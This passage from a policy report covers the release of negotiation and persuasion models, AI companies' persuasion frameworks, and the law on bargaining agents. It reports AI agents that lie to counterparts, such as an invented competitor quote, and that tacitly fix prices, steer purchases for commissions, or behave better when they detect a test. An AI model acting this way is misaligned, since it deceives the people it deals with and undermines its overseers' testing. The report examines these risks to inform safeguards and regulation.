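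The paper also gives the settings that worked and describes one that didn't. When the researchers updated the model after every small batch of answers, reward training collapsed within 500 steps. A newcomer could lose days to that mistake. Results with the reward method varied widely between runs, but someone who had a bad run could try twice more for $56. The recipe isn't specific to Qwen either, since imitation training on Llama-3-8B, another public model, gave the same 61% success rate on 5×5 games.

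Withholding a checkpoint changes a would-be misuser's decision only if

cost with the checkpoint < expected gain < cost without it

Suppose a skilled person needs a day, worth $400, to set up the training. Rebuilding the reward-trained model then costs about $430. Withholding the model would deter someone who expects to gain $100, but not a fraudster who expects $5,000. It would also stop people who lack the skill and can't hire anyone who has it. The case for withholding a frontier model is much stronger, because no ordinary fraud would earn enough to cover the cost of building one.

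Withholding this model achieved little, because it makes frequent errors on small tables of numbers, all of which free linear-programming software solves. Publishing the checkpoints would have let other researchers investigate why three runs of one method turned out so differently, without first repeating the training. Withholding them did little harm, since the training takes little compute to repeat. The decision matters more as a precedent for models trained to bargain or persuade.

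Withholding those models may do more to prevent careless use than deliberate misuse. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to bargain when one side knows more than the other. The reward did not favour lying, and training penalised drift from the original model, but agents trained for a single role became both stronger and less honest. The paper concludes that developers will need honesty constraints, or something similar, before they deploy negotiators trained this way.

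A small firm that downloaded such a checkpoint to save money on purchasing might never discover that the model lies to suppliers. Withholding the checkpoint protects those suppliers because the firm, unlike the fraudster, probably wouldn't have trained a model itself. A prominent warning might also protect them if the firm read it.

### What other researchers warn of, and what they publish

Other papers on strategic agents carry similar warnings. *SidConArena* (2026), which tests agents in a trading game where all players can gain, lists deceptive bargaining, price-fixing and the exploitation of people who have no comparable AI to help them as risks. *TradeWar* (2026) warns that better methods of persuasion and bargaining could be misused in economic or diplomatic dealings. As a safeguard, it describes the work throughout as a limited research exercise that predicts nothing about real trade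 disputes. This should discourage officials from relying on the results, but it does not stop anyone from copying the methods.

*Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) gives the most specific warning. It presents an agent that estimates a person's emotions from their facial expressions and bargains accordingly. The paper warns that a purely selfish version could make aggressive offers when the person looks tired or frustrated, and it calls for informed consent and clear notice in any real use. The code is public, as are anonymised emotion estimates and negotiation records from 66 participants. People who would exploit a tired customer are unlikely to ask for consent, so someone else would have to enforce these safeguards.

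Cheng and You, who trained a 3-billion-parameter model to persuade, acknowledge the potential for misuse and call for technical safeguards and regulatory oversight. Their ethics statement says the experiments involved no human subjects, although 45 people judged transcripts. This may be a matter of definition, since ethics boards don't always count such annotators as subjects. Cheng and colleagues likewise warn that models might persuade people in harmful or covert ways. Their persuaders learned to anticipate counterarguments and handle weak evidence more carefully, skills that would be useful for both honest and deceptive persuasion.

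Researchers with similar material sometimes make opposite decisions about releasing it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can protect its principal against tactics that include deception and prompt injection. It prints its prompts word for word, on the grounds that the tactics are standard in security research and provide "no new attack capability". *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) restricts access to its "convince-wrong" templates, which are prompts for arguing models into wrong answers. Its plan includes an outside review of content safety and different licences for different tiers of access.

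Either publishing or withholding a prompt can be right. Publishing a well-known trick gives attackers nothing new, and defenders need the exact wording to repeat the test, but publishing a template that somebody has refined until it reliably works saves attackers that effort. The case for withholding the "convince-wrong" templates depends on how much better they work than what an attacker would write in an afternoon, which the researchers could measure before deciding.

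### What "not applicable" means

Many of these papers include the checklist of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In one item, authors state whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. They answer yes, no or not applicable, with a short justification. Under the guidelines, "not applicable" means that the paper poses no such risks.

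*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) releases code, settings and task generators but no adapters, much as Nie and colleagues do. It also withholds a collection of text strings that the researchers had optimised by computer for use against models. Its checklist answer on safeguards is "not applicable" because it releases nothing trained, whereas Nie and colleagues present much the same choice as a safeguard. A reader who counted checklist answers would therefore miss a deliberate decision to withhold.

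Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, also answer "not applicable" to the question on safeguards and add that their paper poses no such risks. In answer to the question on effects on society, they mention the risk of misuse in adversarial contexts. The two answers are compatible because the safeguards question covers only high-risk data and models that researchers release, while the society question covers anything people might do with the research. Benac and colleagues release a generator of negotiation games and some simple methods for playing them, which would be of little use to a fraudster.

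Liu and colleagues' paper illustrates a larger gap in the checklist. They warn that negotiation bots could increase market manipulation, collusion and price discrimination, and they urge others to add safeguards and human oversight before any commercial use. On the checklist, they answer "not applicable" for their benchmark, which is fair because it consists of invented negotiation tasks. But a footnote links to a shopping platform they built from the same insights, which negotiates for its users. The platform may well have good safeguards, but the checklist doesn't cover it because they don't count it as part of the paper.

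Liu and colleagues did run one small safety test, in which a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but slipped an extreme clause into the wording, such as a right to refunds for a century. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently spotted and refused such clauses. The team treats this result as a baseline, since a real attacker would adapt after the first refusal.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, released even less. Their agents played 298,357 games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion on a competition platform, and the researchers studied whether knowing how an opponent operates helps an agent. They published a simulator made of equations, and "not applicable" is accurate for it. They did not publish the records of the games or the system that played them, so nobody else can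 reproduce the results from live play, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Privacy is part of the reason they withheld this material, because a small share of the opponents were human.

Zhang and colleagues answered "no" when asked whether they had discussed effects on society. Yet their own classification labelled their agents' conduct as coercive pressure in 22.6% of negotiation games and as manipulative in 8.4% of persuasion games. Fixed rules assigned these labels and no independent person checked them, so the true rates may differ. The experiments that varied the agents' strategy used only automated opponents.

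An answer of "Not applicable" therefore shows that the researchers do not consider the files they are releasing to be high-risk. It doesn't show that anyone tested for misuse, or that the method would be harmless in someone else's hands. It would be more useful to ask researchers what an outsider would need to rebuild whatever they withheld. Nie and colleagues could have answered in one line that it would take one public model, one rented processor and between 4 and 14 hours.

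### Cicero in other people's hands

In 2022 Meta published the code and trained models for Cicero, its Diplomacy-playing agent, which allowed outsiders to run the complete system. But it asked researchers who wanted the human players' messages that Cicero had learned from to apply with a short proposal.

The release soon let Wongkamjan and colleagues run their own games with Cicero. This was useful because a company's claim that its agent is largely honest is more credible when others can test it.

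Publishing Cicero's weights added little danger because the system was so specialised. Its dialogue model was trained to discuss moves on the Diplomacy map, and its planner worked only with that game's rules. Someone who wanted to use Cicero to sell cars would have had to replace most of both. This argument doesn't apply to a general-purpose model. Cicero's method of having a planner choose the goal of each message is much easier to reuse, and someone could learn it from the paper without the weights.

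### How companies treat persuasion

Frontier AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and describe what they will do if a model has them. They revise these frameworks often, so a position from 2024 or 2025 may no longer hold.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risk categories. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the model rated "medium" or lower in every category after safeguards. GPT-4o was rated "medium" for persuasion, as Cheng and You note, one level below a rating that would have blocked its release. In February 2025, OpenAI offered its deep research model in ChatGPT but held it back from the interface that lets other companies build on its models, while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion risks. OpenAI hosts the model in both cases, but the interface makes it far easier to automate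 thousands of conversations.

Two months later OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Under the revised framework, it tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as influence operations.

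Persuasion fits these criteria awkwardly because it works gradually, its measured effects fade over months, and thousands of deaths would be hard to trace to a set of conversations. But gradual harm can also be irreversible, since an election result stands even if some voters later change their minds back. The timing was also unfortunate, because the markedly more persuasive version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues tested dates from March 2025, a month before the change.

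OpenAI's alternatives also depend on it running the model itself. In August 2025 it released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, so someone can run them on their own computers to argue with voters, without an account that OpenAI could close. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity, but that test did not cover persuasion.

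In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company has to make a documented case that the risk is under control. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

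Anthropic took a position between the two. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said the capability was still too poorly understood for it to make commitments. Its usage policy separately forbids influence operations. Poor understanding was a reasonable ground for not committing at the time, but experiments on tens of thousands of people have since weakened it.

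None of these frameworks sets a threshold for bargaining. Even the manipulation threshold would not cover an agent that cheats customers out of $1 million, $10 at a time, because that harm is far below the frameworks' definition of severe. Ordinary consumer protection has to deal with harm on that scale.

### Choosing a test

A threshold is useful only if the test behind it is reliable, and the cheapest tests of persuasion use models as listeners. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, for example, one model tries to talk another into handing over money. The results depend heavily on the listener. In tests by Cheng and You, a single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B over six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B. A company could make the same model look harmless or alarming by changing the listener. Cheng and You also cite a 2024 study by researchers at Anthropic, in which models' ratings of how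 persuasive an argument was agreed poorly with people's ratings.

Tests on people avoid this problem but take longer and cost more, and ethics rules limit what they can include. For example, researchers can ask volunteers to give away part of a £1 bonus but can't try to persuade them to give up their savings. Companies will therefore have the least direct evidence about the most serious forms of manipulation.

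Before releasing a model's weights, a developer should also train a copy to bargain or persuade as well as possible, and then test that copy. Testing only the version on the developer's website is not enough, because further training can make an open model a better bargainer, as Tabacof and Joglekar showed with Gemma 4. OpenAI's exercise with gpt-oss shows that training and testing a copy in this way is practical.

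### Should strategic models be open?

People who favour open release can point to the gap between bargainers in Project Deal. If everyone could run a good bargaining agent on their own computer, a shop would have less of an advantage over its customers. Customers also wouldn't have to depend on a company that may be selling a better agent to the shop.

A good agent would reach more people as a free hosted service than as open weights, since few shoppers want to install a 12-billion-parameter model. Open weights have a clearer advantage in outside testing. Researchers can question a hosted model, but they usually can't retrain it to see what an attacker could achieve, and the company may change it between tests. The finding that training for profit makes a bargaining agent less honest came from an open model.

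The same finding supports the other side. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, honesty declined even though nobody was trying to remove it, so a dishonest negotiator would presumably be easy to make on purpose. Nie and colleagues needed only a small adapter to change what their model could do. A developer can build refusals into an open model, but can't stop a user from training them away.

If a hosted agent starts deceiving pensioners, the company can withdraw it the same day, but it can't withdraw copies of an open model that people have already saved. A company that starts with hosted access can still publish the weights a year later, after seeing how people use the model. This is a good reason to delay release when a model is clearly more capable than anything already public, although customers and outside testers go without the model in the meantime.

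When comparable models are already public, releasing another adds little risk, and the extra components deserve more attention than the base model. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, chose a small open model's replies using a reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations with people. A misuser can't generate those conversations on a rented processor in an afternoon, and paying that many people to talk would cost far more than $28. Researchers with such a component have a much stronger reason to withhold it than Nie and colleagues had to withhold their adapter.

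## Legal limits and duties for agents that bargain and persuade

People who lose money to a bargaining agent may want to know whom they can sue. Suppose a café chain buys coffee beans through an agent. A software company, the *deployer*, built the agent on another company's model and runs it for customers. The agent falsely tells a small roaster that a competitor has quoted $7 a kilo. The roaster believes it, cuts its price from $8 to $7 and sells the chain 1,000 kilos, losing $1,000. The roaster might have a claim against the chain (the principal), the deployer or the model's developer, or it might have no claim at all.

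### Whose contract it is

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it, but it sets out how ordinary contract law can handle deals made by software. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected.

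UNCITRAL's official guide to the Model Law lists factors that help identify this person, including who controlled the system's settings and who benefited from the deal. The café chain set the price limits and got the coffee, so the purchase is the chain's. The chain can't disown it by pointing out that the deployer runs the software.

Article 7 does not specify what the chain owes the roaster. In many countries a seller can cancel a contract they signed because of a material false statement, even if the buyer honestly believed the statement. Damages for fraud usually require knowledge of the falsehood, which the chain lacked. If a manager had told the agent to invent quotes, the fraud would be clear. An instruction to get the lowest price "whatever it takes" is harder to classify. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a principal's state of mind from the system's design and how the principal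 used it, but left the question to judges.

The optional Article 8 sometimes lets a principal disown a deal. The other side can't rely on an automated action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known this. Someone who buys a $500 coffee machine from an agent for $5 should realise that something has gone wrong. Someone who planted the instruction that made the agent sell at that price should realise it too, and the guide includes interference by third parties. But if an agent with a $2,000 budget agrees to pay $2,100, the seller has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the principal will probably have to pay.

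The result is much the same under agency law when a person exceeds their instructions. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this law to customer-service chatbots. It distinguishes actual authority, which is what the business allowed the chatbot to do, from apparent authority, which is what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do. A spending limit that customers don't know about restricts only actual authority.

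Businesses can also set their own rules by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted standard terms for the European Law Institute in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the institute had not approved them as of the May draft. Standard terms would spare a small roaster the cost of writing its own, but a large buyer could still insist that its suppliers take most of the risk.

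### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket date, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

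Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88 plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that reasonable reliance on that information caused a loss. The coffee roaster also relied on false information and lost money, but it would have more trouble proving a duty of care. An airline owes its customers accurate information about fares, but it is less clear what one business owes another while they haggle over a price. A small-claims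 decision also does not bind other courts.

A later Chinese case had the opposite outcome. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*, a chatbot gave a user named Liang incorrect information about university admissions and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost at first instance. The court reasoned that AI lacks legal capacity, so its output can't be a binding offer.

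The outcomes of the two cases are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. Moffatt recovered money he lost by trusting the airline's own sales channel, whereas Liang wanted a sum that the developer never meant to offer. But if software can never express anyone's intent, the validity of contracts between bargaining agents would also be in doubt. The Model Law avoids this problem by treating the software as a tool and attributing the contract to its user.

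An American appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has also treated the user as the one who acts. Perplexity, an AI search company, had a shopping assistant that visited Amazon's site for its users, and Amazon sued the company under laws against unauthorised computer access. On 4 August 2026 the court held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

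The decision gives companies that make agents some protection from computer-access claims, but the judges noted limits to their holding (Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026)). Perplexity's assistant can't operate without a user's direction (Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026)). An agent told only to make as much money as it can, like the ones Bottleneck Labs ran, might be harder to treat as an extension of its user. The ruling also doesn't decide who is liable when an agent lies in a negotiation.

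### Claims against the companies behind the agent

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. That rule works well for Air Canada, which chose the chatbot and put it on its own website. It is harder to apply to the coffee deal, where one company runs the agent and another gives it orders.

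If the roaster recovers $1,000 from the café chain, the chain may try to recover it from the deployer. The Model Law leaves such claims open, so they depend mainly on the chain's contract with the deployer, and software suppliers usually limit their liability in such contracts. The developer is more remote from the dispute, since it has no contract with the roaster and did not choose the task. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, let people claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for a bad bargain.

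So the café chain is the likeliest to have to pay, which is reasonable because it took the benefit and can change its supplier or its instructions. But the roaster will probably never discover the lie. A purely self-interested company is deterred only if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the lie

If one victim in 50 finds out and sues, a company that only has to return the $1,000 expects to lose $20 for each $1,000 it gains. The penalty per case would have to exceed $50,000 to remove the incentive. A cheaper solution is to raise the chance of discovery, for example by requiring companies to keep their agents' records and letting a regulator inspect samples.

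### What the EU's AI Act covers

Regulators have more power where a statute bans the conduct itself. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes effect in stages, some of which were postponed by a 2026 amendment called the digital omnibus. The table applies the Act's main provisions to the coffee agent, assuming the café chain and the roaster are in the EU.

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Does it cover the coffee agent? |
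|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | Yes, since February 2025 | Only if significant harm is likely |
| Notice that one is dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, if the counterpart is a person |
| Duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025 | Indirectly, through the model it runs on |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems (Article 14) | No, mostly from December 2027 | No |

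Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

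The invented quote deceived the roaster and changed its decision, but a loss of $1,000 on one order probably isn't significant harm. The Act's preamble counts damage to financial interests and harm that builds up over time, so a regulator might have a case against an agent that did the same to thousands of suppliers. The preamble also doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm, so the ban can cover more than deliberate misuse, though a company could argue that a lie nobody asked for was not "purposefully" deceptive.

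Because Article 5 protects people's decisions, it probably does not cover an agent that tricks another agent with prompt injection. Article 50 has a similar gap, since it requires developers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In the EU, a car-haggling agent would have to identify itself to a dealer's sales staff, but not to the dealer's software, unlike the agent that Chris Hudson secretly set on his own sales staff.

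Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. Developers must also account for people's tendency to trust a machine too much, which is sensible because reviewers often adopt an agent's view. But a system is high-risk only if its intended use is on a list or it is part of certain regulated products. The list includes decisions about hiring and terms of employment, checks on people's creditworthiness, and systems meant to influence how people vote. A campaign chatbot that argues with voters would be covered, and an employer's agent that negotiates pay might be. Agents that haggle over coffee, cars or telephone bills are not covered.

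Consumer law fills part of the gap. EU law already forbids traders from misleading consumers in ways likely to change their buying decisions, even if the harm is not significant. This rule would not help the roaster, which is a business.

### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The Act also places duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how they can comply. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must always assess, alongside cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation here means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

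A company that signs the code agrees to test its models for this risk, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and report to the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the code appeared, so signing restored a commitment it had dropped. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect them.

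This is the most direct legal response to the persuasion experiments because it applies before anyone uses the model for a particular campaign. It does little about bargaining, because an agent that cheats small suppliers one at a time targets neither a large population's beliefs nor a powerful decision-maker.

### Prices that nobody agreed to raise

Competition law poses a different difficulty because it mostly applies to agreements. American law forbids a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade, and EU law forbids agreements and "concerted practices" between companies. If two shops' agents email each other and agree on a minimum price, a regulator can use the messages as evidence. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee working under a company's direction, so a company can't blame the software.

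But sellers may legally watch each other's public prices and respond independently. After Anthropic removed the private channel between its agents, the agents matched prices on a public board, which would usually be legal for human shopkeepers. If the two shops in the earlier example, which buy an item for $10, both come to charge $16 in this way, they break no law. If competition would otherwise drive the price down to cost, their 100 customers together pay an extra $600 a day, or $219,000 a year.

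Courts have a good reason to allow this. A shop that cuts its price because its rival did is also responding to a public price, and banning such responses would destroy the competition the ban was meant to protect. But the gap matters more now that agents can respond to a rival's price cut within a minute.

Recent state laws in the US close parts of this gap. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers any *common pricing algorithm*, defined as one that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data to set or influence prices. Businesses may not use one as part of a conspiracy or coerce others into adopting its prices. The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Two shops that rent the same pricing agent might fall under the definition, but a plaintiff would still have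 to prove conspiracy or coercion to win.

New York's law on rents, in force since December 2025, goes further. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that coordinates prices among them can be treated as having made an unlawful agreement, even if they never spoke to each other. This removes the need to prove an actual agreement, which is the hardest thing to prove, but the law covers only rented homes. It is also aimed at services that several landlords share, so it fits less easily where each landlord has a separate agent that only reads rivals' advertisements.

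A separate New York law requires many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This notice could warn a buyer that a seller's agent has estimated their reservation price, but it does not have to include the estimate or what other customers paid.

Legislators could instead require companies to test pricing agents against each other before using them. A simulation can show whether prices stay above cost when rivals could profitably undercut them. The main objection is that simulated customers and costs are simpler than real ones, so an agent might pass the test and still keep prices high in a real market, or fail because the test was unrealistic.

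### A duty of loyalty to the user

The agent in the coffee deal at least served its principal, but *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes one that does not. A user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450. It buys the $450 one because the agent's company has a deal with the seller. The user is within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), written for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes that the law should require developers and deployers to act in the user's best interests within the task the user delegates. They would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent and avoid steering users towards their own products or partners at the user's expense. They would need the user's consent to use the data they collect for anything beyond the task. Some high-stakes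 actions, such as certain financial ones, would need the user's approval first.

Under current law, a human broker who took the $450 deal would breach a duty of loyalty. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts alone will extend that duty to AI companies. The law treats the software as a tool, and a tool can't owe a duty. Agency law also normally requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions, and users don't have that control over a developer. They therefore want Congress to legislate. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would register providers of agents with the Federal Trade Commission and forbid agents to benefit their providers to the user's detriment.

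A regulator could use paired tests to check whether commissions steer an agent's choices. It would give the agent the same shopping task many times, with a commission from one seller in half of the runs, and compare how often the agent chose that seller with and without the commission. If the true rates were 50% without the commission and 55% with it, about 1,600 runs of each kind would detect the difference 80% of the time. Software could easily complete that many runs. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) has begun to develop tests of whether agents observably act for the people they serve. The regulator's tests would have to look like ordinary purchases, since some models behave better when they recognise a test.

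Public enforcement matters because a user is unlikely to sue over $25, even after discovering the loss. Genasci Smith and colleagues make the same point and ask Congress to require companies to report serious incidents to the Commission. They suggest starting with health care and finance, where similar duties already exist. This is practical, but it would leave out the shopper with the $450 item.

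It may be hard to say who owes the duty of loyalty and what it requires. *AI Agents are not ready* notes that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an agent does, so no single party controls its loyalty. Limiting each company's duty to what it controls would help, though two companies could still blame each other for a bad purchase. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* asks whether a loyal agent must only avoid harming its user or must actively advance the user's interests. An agent that accepts the first price within budget might meet the first standard but not the second.

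The most serious objection is that loyalty to the principal does not protect the counterpart. The agent that invented a $7 quote was loyal to the café chain, and a stronger duty to get the best price could make such lies more common. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to represent their clients diligently but forbid them to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. The rules treat most statements about the settlement a client would accept as ordinary bargaining. A similar rule for agents would allow the chain's agent to hide its price limit but not to invent a competitor's quote. A regulator could test for such lies by giving an agent a complete set of real quotes and comparing them with what the agent tells simulated suppliers.

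### Letting the counterpart check the mandate

Another proposal, from Genasci Smith and colleagues, is for agents to carry digital credentials that identify the user, the company running the agent and the limits of the agent's authority. Today an agent often logs in with its user's own credentials, so a shop or bank can't tell that it is dealing with software or what the user has authorised. The new credentials would mainly prevent unauthorised deals, and a counterpart could check them automatically. A seller who had seen the limits could not later claim to have been unaware of them.

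A credential that reads "authorised up to $2,000" reveals the most a bargaining agent's user might pay. A safer design would let the seller check only whether the agent may accept a particular deal, and only after the seller had committed to a price. Without that commitment, the seller could find the limit by asking about $1,500, $1,600 and so on.

### Certifying that an agent understands its client

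Honest, loyal agents can still buy the wrong thing. The Project Swap researchers propose certifying agents and cite the rules for human representatives. Colliander reports, for example, that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price. Certification could keep the weakest agents off the market, which would help people who can't tell that their agent is weak. The researchers propose testing whether an agent has understood its client, which would catch mistakes such as buying a duplicate snowboard.

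An examiner can test an agent's bargaining skill once per version, but its understanding of a client's preferences has to be tested for each client. After the opening interview, the client could make ten choices between pairs of items while the agent predicted each answer. If the pass mark were eight and errors were independent, an agent that is right 61% of the time, the rate Anthropic found for books, would pass about 18% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time would pass about 93% of the time. The test would take a minute or two, which is excessive for a book but not for a flat, and it would screen out most of the agents that had misunderstood their clients.

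A certificate would also need to expire each time the developer updates the model, which may be every few months. If the exam is costly, this would favour large companies that can afford to repeat it.

Certifying agents one at a time misses the harm they do together. Two pricing agents could both pass every test of skill, honesty and loyalty and still hold the price at $16, because that price serves each shop best. SIPRI argues that making individual agents safer can't by itself prevent such problems. It suggests that bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, the network of national AI safety institutes and the industry's Frontier Model Forum could coordinate joint testing. It also calls for a "social contract" of shared norms on how agents may treat one another. A competition authority would have to help write those norms, because agents that cooperate with each other may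 do so at their customers' expense.
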